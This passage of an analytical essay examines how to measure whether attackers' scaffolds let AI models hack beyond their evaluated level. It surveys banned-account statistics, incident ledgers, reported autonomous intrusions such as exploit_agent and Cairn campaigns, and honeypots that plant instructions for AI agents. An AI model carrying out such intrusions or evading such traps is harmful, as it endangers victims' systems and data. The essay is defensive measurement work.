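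Copying also means that the number of groups overstates the chance that any of them will succeed. If the 300 groups all use variations on 30 scaffolds, and groups with the same scaffold succeed or fail together, there are only 30 independent chances, and the probability that someone finds a solution falls from 95% to about 26%. But once one group succeeds and publishes its work, the other 299 can have the same ability within days. A developer trying to anticipate what the best user can do should therefore count distinct scaffolds under development rather than runs or accounts.

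As the number of users grows, more of them will also do unusually well by luck, and a developer could mistake them for experts. Suppose 1,000 users make ten runs each, and every run has a 5% chance of success. About 11 or 12 of these users will succeed at least three times, which gives them a success rate of 30% or more. To tell luck from skill, the developer can select the most successful users from one month and check only their runs from the next. The lucky users' success rate will fall back to about 5%, while someone with a much better scaffold should continue to do well, as long as the targets are similar.

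### Holding the model fixed

Even a real rise in success within a narrow task type could come from a new model. Comparing runs on the same model version is the most direct way to rule this out. If success on one task type rises from 10% to 25% over six months on an unchanged model, users must have changed something else, such as the scaffold, the budget or their own skill.

This design assumes that the model version stays the same and that the same kinds of people keep using it for the same tasks. But a developer can adjust safeguards without changing the model's name. If a classifier stops blocking some security work, success rises even though every scaffold is the same. Developers also improve the scaffolds in products such as Claude Code while the model stays fixed, so some scaffold improvements don't come from users.

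When a newer model comes out, the users who stay on the old one aren't a random sample, because people match models to tasks. In February 2026, according to Anthropic, paying Claude.ai users chose Opus, then its most capable class of model, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. If users take their hardest targets to the new model, the success rate on the old model may rise because the targets left there are easier.

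A developer can also hold the task fixed. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) compared sessions in which people gave nearly identical opening requests to two Perplexity products, a search product and an agent called Computer. Computer worked on its own for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for the search product, and the rate of dissatisfaction per request was 55% lower with Computer.

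The equivalent for hacking would be to compare two scaffolds attacking the same known flaw in the same version of a program. The design assumes that people who make matching requests have equivalent tasks, but they may turn to the agent only after a search has failed, or expect less of one product than the other. The two products may also use different models, and user satisfaction is weaker evidence of success than a working exploit.

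### The same users before and after a new tool

If someone publishes a new attack framework in May, a developer can compare the April and June success rates of the users who adopted it. Each user's general skill is much the same in both months, so skill differences between users don't affect the comparison. The comparison is valid only if nothing else affecting success changed when they adopted the framework.

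Studies of software developers show how hard it is to separate more use from more capability. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and counted their commits, or recorded sets of changes to a program. In the first week after developers began using agents that work alongside them, commits rose by 259% relative to similar developers. After 21 to 30 weeks, the increase had settled at 109%.

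Much of the initial jump probably had little to do with AI. The researchers ran the same analysis on Docker, a software packaging tool with no AI in it, and found an increase of 413% in the first week and 23% in the long run. People tend to pick up a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work. A criminal group may likewise download a framework because it has just chosen a target and can spend all week on it. Researchers can reduce this bias by waiting a few months before measuring, and can look for it by checking whether a tool that shouldn't matter appears to have an effect.

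New models are harder to control for. Adoption of Claude Code rose sharply around the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so many developers got a new scaffold and a new model at almost the same time. Comparing each developer before and after adoption would attribute the effects of both to the scaffold.

### Adopters and non-adopters

A comparison group can separate the effect of the new framework from changes that affect everyone. Suppose adopters go from 10% success to 18%, while non-adopters go from 8% to 12%. Adopters gained 8 points and non-adopters gained 4, so the estimated effect of the framework is the difference, 4 points. Economists call this design difference-in-differences.

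This comparison assumes that adopters would also have gained 4 points without the framework. This is doubtful, because people who seek out new tools are often improving in other ways. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, partly addresses this problem by comparing them only with non-adopting projects that looked about as likely to adopt, judging by their earlier activity. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) compares projects that adopted agents earlier with those that adopted them later. Later adopters are probably more like early adopters than non-adopters are, but the study had no data on how heavily each project used its agent.

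Matching adopters with non-adopters on past activity can't account for plans or skills that left no trace. Comparing the two groups' trends before adoption is a partial check. If adopters' success was already rising faster in March and April, the framework can't have caused that part of the gap. Similar trends before May make it more believable that the groups are comparable, but don't prove it, since an adopter could hire an expert in the same week it downloads the framework.

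Members of the comparison group may also have privately adopted a similar tool. To avoid this, Demirer and colleagues compared developers with similar ones from exactly a year earlier, when fewer had access to AI tools. This works for measuring the total effect of AI, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of scaffolds, because the earlier users also had older models. A study of attack frameworks would need a comparison group from the same months. Some of its members would probably have private scaffolds, so the study would underestimate the effect of the public framework.

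*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) comes closest to comparing better scaffolds with worse ones. It divides 509 open-source projects that adopted coding agents by how much AI configuration they had saved with their code. 236 projects had none and 273 had some, but only 40 had any that coordinated agents. The projects with configuration were also more popular and more active, so their developers may have had better engineering habits. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of habits that stayed constant, but not of habits that improved while the developers were building their scaffolds.

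Randomly assigning scaffolds would avoid the bias that arises when users choose whether to adopt them. A developer could give a new scaffold to a random half of a group of vetted penetration testers, keep the model and practice targets the same, and compare the two halves. The comparison would measure how much the scaffold helps those testers, but not how far attackers have got with private scaffolds.

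### Following a cohort

A developer can follow one group of users who started at the same time, rather than comparing whoever uses a model each month. Beginners who join later then can't lower the average, as they may have done with the longest turns in Claude Code.

Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The tool's effect on their commits fell and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, and rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Among people who adopted GitHub's autocomplete tool in mid-2022, when its underlying model didn't change, the effect didn't grow after the first spike. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the later gains came mainly from better models, not from users learning.

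This is a reason not to assume that a rise after release must come from users' scaffolds. The timing for Claude Code is suggestive, although Anthropic was improving the product during the same months. The autocomplete result is weaker evidence about agents, because users can build little around a tool that suggests the next line of code, whereas they can add tools, memory and sub-agents to an agent. Commits also measure how much people produce, not whether an agent can complete a task it used to fail.

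Following a cohort works only if its members stay. If the least successful leave, the average rises without anyone improving. This is a serious problem with attackers, because developers ban accounts and the people behind them return under new names or with stolen keys. A cohort of accounts that survived for a year would consist mostly of lawful users and of attackers who were good at hiding, and the developer wouldn't know how many of those attackers had been there from the start.

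### Do experienced users get better?

Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index report, on general use of Claude, shows what these methods can measure with ordinary telemetry. It compared conversations from 5 to 12 February by people who had signed up at least six months earlier with those by everyone else. Claude judged which conversations succeeded, and the success rate was about 5 percentage points higher for the earlier group.

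Differences in the tasks people chose explain some of this gap, but apparently not most of it. When the researchers compared people only within the same narrow task, such as valuing a particular company, the gap shrank to about 3 points. When they also controlled for the model, the country and the type of use (work, personal or coursework), it rose to about 4.

Anthropic suggests three explanations for what remains. People may learn to use Claude better with practice. Early users may have been more technical from the start (a cohort difference). Or people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude, leaving only satisfied users in the data.

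Departures alone could produce a gap of the observed size. Suppose 100 people sign up. Half succeed 60% of the time and half succeed 70% of the time, so the average is 65%. If 40 of the less successful half leave within six months, the remaining 60 people average 68.3%. New users with the original mix would still average 65%, so the study would find a gap of 3.3 points even though nobody had learned anything.

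One week of data also can't separate learning from differences between cohorts. On any given date, everyone who has used Claude for a year signed up a year ago, so the effects of experience and sign-up date can't be distinguished. Following the same people for another six months would help, but they would probably also get new models in that time. To isolate learning, Anthropic would have to follow people who kept using one model version and compare them with newcomers to that version.

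Even a proven learning effect wouldn't show that scaffolds had improved. Experienced users in the study went back and forth with Claude more, which is a change in how the operator works. Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than time since sign-up. In the Claude Code study, sessions reached verified success 15% of the time when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 28% to 33% of the time when they seemed at least intermediate. Anthropic compared sessions within the same month, subject, kind of work and band of estimated value. In data on hacking runs, a better operator could therefore easily be mistaken for a better scaffold unless the developer measured both.

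### The rise in risk among banned accounts

The largest published change in attackers' use of a model needs the same treatment. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts scoring medium risk or higher on ARiES, which adds up threat, vulnerability and impact, rose from 33.5% in the first half of their study year to 56.1% in the second. They see this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily, but say better detection may have contributed. Better scaffolds or several other changes could also have caused the rise.

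New models are one plausible explanation. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, so attackers in the second half of the study had access to stronger models for most of that period. Because ARiES awards points for how far the model can enable the requested harm, a user who made the same request with the same scaffold in both halves could score higher the second time. Anthropic could compare accounts that used the same model version in each half to check this.

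If Anthropic's classifiers became better at recognising attacks inside live networks, Anthropic would have found more of the dangerous accounts in the second half even if their number had not grown. Running the later classifiers on stored records from the first half would show how many such accounts the earlier classifiers had missed.

The selection of cases may have changed for other reasons. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a new section on malicious attacks on computers, networks and infrastructure. It took effect on 15 September 2025, near the middle of the study. Staff may have investigated or banned different accounts after that, though the only evidence for this is the timing. If more attackers moved from chat to long agent sessions, more of the serious cases would also have had enough detail to qualify for the study.

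Detection and selection would have had to change a lot to explain the whole rise in the share of accounts at medium risk or above, though they could explain part of it. Suppose that a third of all malicious accounts were truly at medium risk or above in both halves, and that every malicious account had a 30% chance of ending up in the study in the first half. If low-risk accounts kept that 30% chance in the second half, the others would have needed a chance of about 76%, roughly two and a half times as high, to make up 56% of the sample.

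Attackers' techniques changed much less than their scores did. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves. Looking up accounts on a victim's system became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while developing malware and other capabilities fell by 12%. Guru and colleagues take these shifts as evidence that more attackers were working inside live networks. This reading is reasonable, but the shifts look small compared with the two-thirds increase in the share of accounts at medium risk or above.

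One possible reason is that the published figure depends on a cut-off. If many accounts in the first half scored just below medium, a few extra points each would have moved a large share of them into that category. Those points could have come from a stronger model or a more valuable victim. Average scores for each half, both overall and for threat, vulnerability and impact separately, would show how much risk had risen and in which component.

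Better scaffolds remain a possible explanation for the higher scores, because an account could use the same 16 techniques in both halves but have an agent link them together only in the second. The published figures don't divide the accounts by scaffold within each half, so they can't show whether this became more common or whether it raised the scores. They also don't include success rates, so even if better scaffolds caused the whole increase, Anthropic would know that the attackers it caught had become more worrying, but not how much more often their attacks worked.

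## Evidence from outside developers' logs

Anthropic's study of banned accounts covers only Claude users, but attackers can choose other models. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes a campaign that ran in August and September. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) reports that the attackers used a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu in 13 of their 25 operations and DeepSeek models in the other 12. If they used no other models, no American developer has a record of any of these operations.

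Other attackers divide their work between different AI developers' models. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a Chinese espionage group used a switching tool to send requests to Claude, Gemini or Codex. *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (Riley, 2026) reports that another group with suspected links to China seems to have run open-weight models inside cloud accounts it had broken into. When attackers run models this way, no AI company receives the prompts.

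Victims, investigators and software vendors can fill some of these gaps, and they often know whether an attack worked. But measuring AI's success rate also requires the number of failed attempts and evidence that a model carried out the attacks, and very few outside sources provide all of this.

### Incident ledgers

*AI Hacking Incidents* is a public list of attacks in which, according to published reports, the attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it. It had 289 entries on 17 November 2026.

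| Year | Incidents | AI carried out part or all of the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

The AI ran on its own in 25 of the 92 cases in the last column and was semi-autonomous in the other 67. In the remaining 197 incidents, it only assisted a person.

The ledger counts published reports, which by its own account show "what got noticed and written up". If security firms looked harder for AI in 2026, or found that reports about it drew more readers, the number of entries would have grown without any change in what attackers did.

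The rise from 16% to 45% in the share of attacks carried out by AI is harder to attribute to increased reporting, because more reporting of every kind of attack would leave that share unchanged. Reporting could explain the whole rise only if attacks carried out by AI had become about four times as likely to enter the ledger, relative to other attacks. That seems like a large change, although an autonomous attack is more newsworthy than an AI-written phishing email.

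Many of the ledger's early entries are frauds that used cloned voices or faked video calls, with no computer system for an agent to break into. If such frauds made up less of the ledger in 2026, the share of attacks run by AI would have risen for that reason alone. Studies of hacking that use the ledger can avoid this by counting only the intrusions.

The ledger lists 146 incidents as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. These grades rate the evidence that attackers used AI, not whether the attacks succeeded. Entries for 2024 include attempts to impersonate the chief executives of Ferrari and the security firm Wiz, and an attempt can be graded "confirmed" even if it fooled nobody. Each entry covers a whole operation, so a campaign against 600 firewalls counts as one entry, as does a single phone call.

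Only 119 of the 289 entries name the model. The other 170 can't be compared with any model's test score, however good the evidence is otherwise. Two or more independent publishers reported 57 of the incidents, a single publisher reported 201, and 31 are known only through an incident database. MIT's tracker, which uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, carries a warning that the reports are voluntary and vary in quality and detail.

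The ledger's creator, the security writer Daniel Miessler, also tracks public attack frameworks. His *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026) counts 154, of which 14 have appeared in real attacks by 26 groups and 7 are tied to confirmed breaches. Records of real attacks are much better evidence than download counts, since they show that somebody used the framework against a real target. But a framework joins the seven after a single confirmed breach, however many attempts its users made, so the figures don't show that attackers succeed half the time. The index also doesn't include private frameworks.

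### Google's investigations

Google has an unusually wide view of attacks because it develops Gemini and owns Mandiant, which victims hire to investigate break-ins. In May, September and November 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group published reports on attackers' use of AI.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, describes the first case in which Google believes an attacker used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers know about before the vendor does. The exploit let an intruder who already had a valid password skip the second login step in a popular open-source administration tool. Criminals planned to use it against many targets at once.

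Google has high confidence that a model helped find the flaw and turn it into an exploit, though it doesn't think the model was Gemini. The exploit's code had long explanatory comments, a tidy textbook style and an invented severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a chatbot to write the code. Google also points out that the flaw was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, a kind of flaw that models are good at noticing and conventional scanners tend to miss.

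Nobody knows how well the exploit would have worked in a mass attack, because Google told the vendor about the flaw and may have stopped the criminals from using it. The case therefore provides evidence about finding flaws and writing exploits, but little about success against live targets.

The September report includes a case with a much clearer outcome. An attacker who had already broken into an organisation's cloud systems combined a coding chatbot with a prompt and instruction files. The resulting agents scanned for weaknesses and collected login details. They also fixed their own errors and changed network addresses without an operator. CyberInsider reports that the attacker built and launched the operation in under six hours and obtained thousands of credentials belonging to other parties.

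There is good evidence for both the theft and the AI's part in it, but the number of attempts is missing. Taking 5,000 credentials from 10,000 systems would mean the agents were very effective, while taking that many after scanning ten million would mean they mostly found the few systems that somebody had left open. Google considered the operation's speed and independence new, but not its techniques, so the case is stronger evidence that AI increases the speed and scale of attacks than that it raises the success rate on hard tasks.

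In September, Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems to find and exploit zero-days. Two months later it reported something close, after investigators found an exposed server with a framework called exploit_agent, connected to several models. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system compared widely used software before and after each patch, worked out what the vendor had fixed, then wrote an exploit and ran it. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both discovery and exploitation "without a human in the loop".

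These flaws already had patches, so exploit_agent had an easier task than finding zero-days. The server also held data stolen from victims, which shows that the operator had broken into something. But Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, notes that the server also contained password-guessing scripts, so some or all of the data may have been stolen using guessed passwords. A comment in one of the files described exploit_agent as a "pilot". Judging its ability would require knowing how many patches it examined and how many of its exploits worked on somebody else's system.

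Google also found attackers using public frameworks, including Cairn and PentAGI, against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. The FBI issued an alert about another framework, ARTEX, on 13 November. Google says these frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. Counts of detected attacks will therefore overrepresent noisy agents, and may entirely miss groups whose agents work quietly.

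John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said in September that "all threat actors" can now be assumed to use AI in some way. If he is right, finding that an attack involved AI is no longer informative, and investigators would have to record how much of the work the AI did.

### Unit 42's campaigns

Investigators can sometimes measure the AI's share of the work from the victim's side. Dekel and Fakterman tracked more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026 in which attackers broke into a web server, installed a small remote-control program, and handed control to an agent. Faisal (2026) reports in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* that the median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds while a person was working and 1.4 seconds after the agent took over. In one attack, the agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity over two days.

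The victim's records can therefore be used to separate the human part of an intrusion from the agent's part, even when nobody knows which model was involved. The agents also left headings and notes about their reasoning in the scripts they ran. These clues work only while attackers don't hide them. A scaffold that deleted the notes and waited 20 seconds between commands would make the agent look much more like a person.

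The campaigns resemble AISI's ranges in that the agent starts with access and has to work outwards. One agent tried five ways of gaining higher privileges after earlier attempts failed, and another used stolen logins to move from a Linux server to a Windows one. Ranges test this kind of recovery and chaining. However, people set the objectives and made the strategic decisions, and the agents relied on public tools and known flaws. Faisal also doesn't report how many campaigns had an agent that made no progress, and we would need that number to compare the campaigns with a range.

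Agents can also work quickly against larger organisations. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who used autonomous agents to get into an enterprise network within hours. This is one successful case, so it can't show how often such attacks fail.

The campaign with the Zhipu and DeepSeek models comes closer to giving a success rate. The attackers used a modified version of Cairn, an open-source penetration-testing framework that logs its own activity. Unit 42 found unauthorised access or data retrieval at 10 of at least 19 organisations. Cairn's logs recorded access to more than a million member records at an American teachers' union.

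Unit 42 couldn't match every operation to a target, so the share of operations that succeeded is unknown. If each of the 25 operations attacked one of exactly 19 organisations, 10 of which were breached, then between 10 and 16 operations succeeded, or 40% to 64%. The range depends on how many of the six operations left over after one attempt at each target were further successes at organisations already breached. The true share could fall outside this range, because some operations may have had several targets and there may have been more than 19 organisations.

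People chose the targets, supplied the initial research for some operations, and could step in during an operation. Unit 42 blames the break-ins on basic problems such as weak or default passwords and cloud services left open to the internet, so these targets were much easier than a hardened range.

### A campaign with a denominator

In a case from October, Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found control panels for Cairn that an attacker had left open to the public. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) reports that over a couple of weeks he watched a Chinese-speaking hacker break into websites belonging to more than 100 companies. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) reports that over 1,200 websites were attacked and that a successful intrusion cost roughly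 $50.

This works out at about 8%, though it divides companies by websites, and one company may own several sites. If $50 is the total cost divided by the number of successes, the hacker spent around $5,000, or about $4 for each website attacked. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution of the Zero Energy range cost $168, but a company's website is a very different target, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily show that criminals have become more efficient than the testers. EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026) says that most of the targets were online stores. Reuters, which first reported the case, couldn't determine whether the hacker had stolen any data.

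These figures would be much more useful if a second campaign used the same framework and budget against similar stores a few months later. A rise from 8% to 20% would then suggest better agents, unless the stores had become easier to attack or the hacker had learned to choose them more carefully.

Exposed servers like this one may be the best outside evidence of what attackers' agents can do, because they record failures as well as successes and often contain the scaffold itself. But they come from attackers careless enough to leave them open. A group that is good at building scaffolds is probably better than average at securing its servers, so the most capable attackers are likely to be missing.

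Almost all of these intrusions used weaknesses that defenders already knew about. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had taken over a weakly defended network in tests in April 2026, and the best open-weight models were probably four to seven months behind the leaders, so it is not surprising that agents were breaking in with default passwords in August and September. The cases show that criminals were using abilities already seen in testing, which the test alone couldn't establish, but they are weak evidence that anyone had gone beyond those abilities.

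### Time to exploitation

Some security data include attacks whether or not anyone recognised the attacker's tools. If AI is making exploits easier to write, attackers should need less time to turn a newly disclosed flaw into an attack, which is what systems such as exploit_agent are built to do.

Time to exploitation has been falling for years, though. Mandiant estimated an average of 63 days for flaws exploited in 2018 and 2019, 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and five days for 2023. Most of that fall came before language models could reliably write exploits, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was the cause.

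The average time from patch to exploit can also fall when attackers are no faster. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in one year, eight of them 20 days after the patch and two 10 days before it. The average is 14 days. If the next year they exploit six flaws 20 days after the patch and four 10 days before it, the average drops to 8 days, although they still take 20 days to exploit a patched flaw.

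Recently disclosed flaws also make exploitation look faster than it is. If an analyst looks on 1 December at flaws disclosed on 1 November, every exploited one will have been exploited within 30 days, because the slower attacks haven't happened yet. To avoid this error, the analyst has to track each group of flaws for the same number of days after disclosure.

The measured time to exploitation also depends on what counts as an exploit. After developers patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Google found that most of them didn't work and that AI had probably written them. An index based on the first published exploit would have recorded a very short time, even if the first working attack came weeks later.

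AI's effect might be easier to detect by comparing products. A system that reads the code before and after a patch can work more easily on open-source software, whose developers publish both versions, than on a network appliance whose maker keeps the code secret. If the time to exploitation fell by ten days for open-source web applications and by two for closed appliances, causes that affect both equally couldn't explain the eight-day difference. The result would still show only that something had made published code quicker to exploit, and it would need support from cases where investigators had found the agent.

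### Counts of exploited flaws

Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. A jump from 11 to 22 would be very unlikely by chance if each zero-day were a separate event, but often they aren't. One group may use several flaws in a single attack, and one investigation may uncover all of them at once.

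More important, nobody has shown how many of the 22 involved AI. Defenders now use AI to search for flaws and examine suspicious activity, so they may be discovering zero-day attacks they would have missed a year ago. Google also found that vulnerability disclosures and exploits both nearly doubled between January and August. If the two grew at the same rate, attackers exploited about the same share of disclosed flaws as before but had more flaws to choose from, many of which lawful researchers may have found with AI.

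Governments also list flaws that attackers have exploited. The best-known list is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, kept by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. CISA adds a flaw when it has reliable evidence of exploitation and defenders can do something about it. The catalogue is therefore good evidence that attacks succeeded, but it lists each flaw only once, however many attackers used it, and it isn't designed to record whether an agent wrote the exploit.

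These lists also leave out the kind of attack that agents seem to make most often. A default password or an open cloud service usually has no vulnerability number, so the campaign against 600 firewalls with weak passwords would not have added an entry. AI could therefore greatly increase the number of break-ins without making the lists grow faster than usual.

Measures of what attackers do once inside have the same problem. OECD's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* (2026) reports the security company CrowdStrike's finding that breakout time averaged 29 minutes in 2025. Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another one. Agents could shorten it, as Unit 42's command timings suggest, but so could stolen administrator passwords. The average also leaves out intruders who never reach a second machine, so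 it doesn't measure how often attackers succeed.

### Decoy servers

A defender who wants to count failed attacks can set up a decoy server, or honeypot. It looks like a real system but has no legitimate users, so every visitor is an attacker, a scanner or someone who got there by mistake. The owner can record each command and knows exactly what the visitor managed to do.

To recognise AI agents, the server's owner can add text aimed at language models, such as a line asking any AI that reads it to give a harmless, unusual reply. A conventional script ignores the line because it isn't programmed to respond. A person might follow it out of curiosity but would take several seconds to read it and type, so an appropriate reply within a second or two suggests a model.

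Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, ran an early version of this trap. Over about three months in 2024 and 2025, its servers recorded roughly eight million attack attempts and identified eight possible AI agents, or about one in a million. If the trap had wrongly flagged just one ordinary attempt in a million, it would have reported about eight agents even if none were real, so the researchers had to examine each case by hand. Agents are far more common now, so the old count is a poor guide to current numbers.

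False positives remain a problem even when agents are less rare. Suppose a network of decoys receives a million visits, 100 of them from agents. If it detects 80% of the agents and wrongly flags 0.01% of the other visitors, it will flag 80 agents and about 100 visitors that aren't agents. Requiring several signs, such as a sensible answer to a new question followed by a change of plan, would remove many of the false positives but also miss more agents.

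False negatives may be increasing. Developers train newer models to ignore instructions hidden in the text they read, because criminals can use such instructions to hijack customers' agents. As models improve, fewer of them will follow the trap's hidden instructions, and the number of agents it detects could fall while the real number grows. Attackers can also remove the hidden text before it reaches the model.

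Decoys are more valuable for measuring how often attackers succeed. An owner could run the same three decoys for a year, one with a default password, one with a known flaw and one with several machines that an intruder must get through in order. If 4 of 200 suspected agents got through the hardest decoy in the first quarter and 40 of 500 did in the last, the success rate would have risen from 2% to 8% on a target that hadn't changed. Growth in visits wouldn't affect this comparison. Neither would attackers' habit of moving to easier victims, provided the owner analyzed each decoy separately.

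The decoy's owner would not know which models the visitors used, so a new model could have caused the rise. Visitors might also differ from one quarter to the next, and a decoy becomes less useful once attackers learn to recognise it. Decoys mostly attract automated campaigns that attack whatever they find, and a group that spends weeks preparing to break into one particular ministry has no reason to visit one.

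### Flaws that maintainers confirm

Lawful bug hunting gives the clearest proof that an agent succeeded at a difficult task. When an agent reports a flaw, the software's maintainers can reproduce it, decide whether it is serious and publish a fix. They have no reason to accept false reports, which waste their time. A confirmed flaw in a widely used program also can't be one planted for a practice exercise.

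In June 2025, XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing, said that its AI system had reached the top of the American ranking on HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay for reports of security flaws. The system had produced nearly 1,060 reports, and companies had fixed 130 of the reported flaws by then. Others were still under review, so at least 12% were real and worth fixing. XBOW's staff checked every report before sending it, so the figure reflects the combined work of the system and its reviewers.

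The ranking is weaker evidence than the fixes because it depends heavily on how many valid reports someone submits, which favors software that can examine thousands of websites. A human hunter who found one extraordinary flaw in the same period might rank much lower. To measure capability, the developer would want to know how difficult the confirmed flaws were and whether experts had already searched the same code without finding them.

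Companies usually keep the number of failures private. If a company announces that its agents found 50 confirmed flaws in a browser, the agents may have produced 60 reports or 6,000, and the company may have spent $5,000 or $5 million. The browser's maintainers can count the false reports they received, but not the ones the company discarded first. They also can't verify how much of the search an agent did, and a company that sells an AI product has a reason to give the agent most of the credit.

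These users are also unlike most attackers. Google, for example, uses an agent called Big Sleep to look for vulnerabilities. A large developer can give its agents plenty of computing power, expert supervision and models that the public doesn't have, and can run them without safeguards that get in the way. Its successes are good evidence of what current models can do under favourable conditions, which is closer to latent capability than to what criminals achieve. An attacker who finds a flaw still has to write a reliable exploit, reach the target and avoid being noticed.

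Reports from independent researchers who use a public model with their own scaffold are more informative about capability in real use. These researchers are subject to the model's safeguards and pay for their own tokens, and maintainers' confirmation of their findings is equally strong evidence. Bounty platforms could learn a lot by asking each researcher for the model version, the scaffold, the approximate cost and the number of discarded reports. Researchers might not want to reveal a scaffold that earns them money, but the platform could publish only totals.

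### What would come nearest to ground truth

The best evidence would combine several records of the same operation. The attacker's server, if investigators obtained it, would show the scaffold and every attempt, including failed ones. The victims' systems would show which attempts worked and what the intruder reached. The developer's log would add the model version, the safeguards and when a person intervened.

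Investigators could match these records by time and content. If a model wrote an unusual file name at 14:03:07 and a file with that name appeared on a victim's server two seconds later, the two records almost certainly describe the same attack. Unit 42's investigation of the Cairn campaign already combined the framework's logs with evidence from affected organisations. It lacked the developer's records, which will always be missing when open-weight models run on private machines.

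Overlapping lists could also help estimate how many attacks nobody has counted. Ecologists use this method for animal populations. If one list has a incidents, another has b, and m incidents appear on both, the estimated total is

a × b / m.

Suppose incident-response companies know of 60 intrusions by agents, developers know of 50, and 15 are on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 50 / 15 = 200, of which 95 are on at least one list. This formula assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. Noisy attacks probably do tend to appear on both, in which case the true total is higher. The ledger's 57 incidents with several publishers can't be used this way, because publishers read and repeat each other's reports.

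Records that match victims' evidence with developers' logs would still cover only the attackers whom investigators caught. Decoy systems kept unchanged for a year would add a success rate that doesn't depend on catching anyone, and confirmed vulnerabilities would cover the hardest discoveries, which rarely show up in ordinary break-ins. To match the records, victims would have to share evidence they often prefer to keep private, and developers would have to search customers' logs. A trusted third party could hold the matching data and return only the results, but the companies would first have to agree on what counts as an attempt and as a success.

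## What it would take to show that users have passed the evaluated level

Matched records from a victim, an attacker's server and a developer could prove that an agent broke into a network. They couldn't prove that a better scaffold had taken the model past its test results. An argument for that conclusion needs four premises:

1. Users completed a task with a particular model.
2. The model's evaluation, on a comparable task, indicated that it could not do this.
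3. The model did the decisive work, rather than a person or a conventional tool.
4. The difference came from the scaffold, not from an easier target, a bigger budget or a changed model.

If all four are true, scaffolding has raised realized capability above the evaluated level. Each of them is open to a serious objection.

### What could be wrong with each premise

A confirmed break-in is evidence that users have passed the evaluated level only if it's known which model the attacker used. Some resellers secretly substitute other models, and some attackers switch between several. The exact version matters too, because versions within a model family can differ in hacking ability. According to *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on one Anthropic release, Opus 4.8 is better at hacking than Opus 4.7 but well behind Mythos. The evidence would have to include the exact version from the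 developer's log and confirmation of the result from a victim or vendor.

It is harder to show that the evaluation indicated the model couldn't do the task, because a low score is usually only a lower bound. In its system card for GPT-5, the document on the model's abilities and risks published at release, OpenAI says that the model's cyber results "likely represent lower bounds" because better scaffolding could raise them substantially. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) quotes this passage.

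A model can also fail a test through bad luck. If it fails a task 30 times out of 30, its true success rate could still be as high as about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. At a true rate of 5%, a user with the same scaffold as the testers would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

Failures are more convincing if the test task was easier than the real one, the testers tried several scaffolds, and the score had stopped rising as the budget increased. Irregular already does part of this in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which gives "best-harness success rates", the rates achieved by the most successful scaffold, for attacks on commonly used systems. A user who exceeds that figure has done better than every scaffold the testers tried.

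The objection to the third premise is that a person or a conventional tool may have supplied the step that made the attack work. Investigators can test this by removing one contribution at a time, for example by replacing the model with a fixed script or withholding the operator's hints.

Some kinds of human help don't weaken the evidence of a model's capability. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, separate help with incidental obstacles from help that makes up for the agent's own limitations. Solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots, is usually incidental to a hacking task, but telling the agent which machine to attack next is help with the hacking itself.

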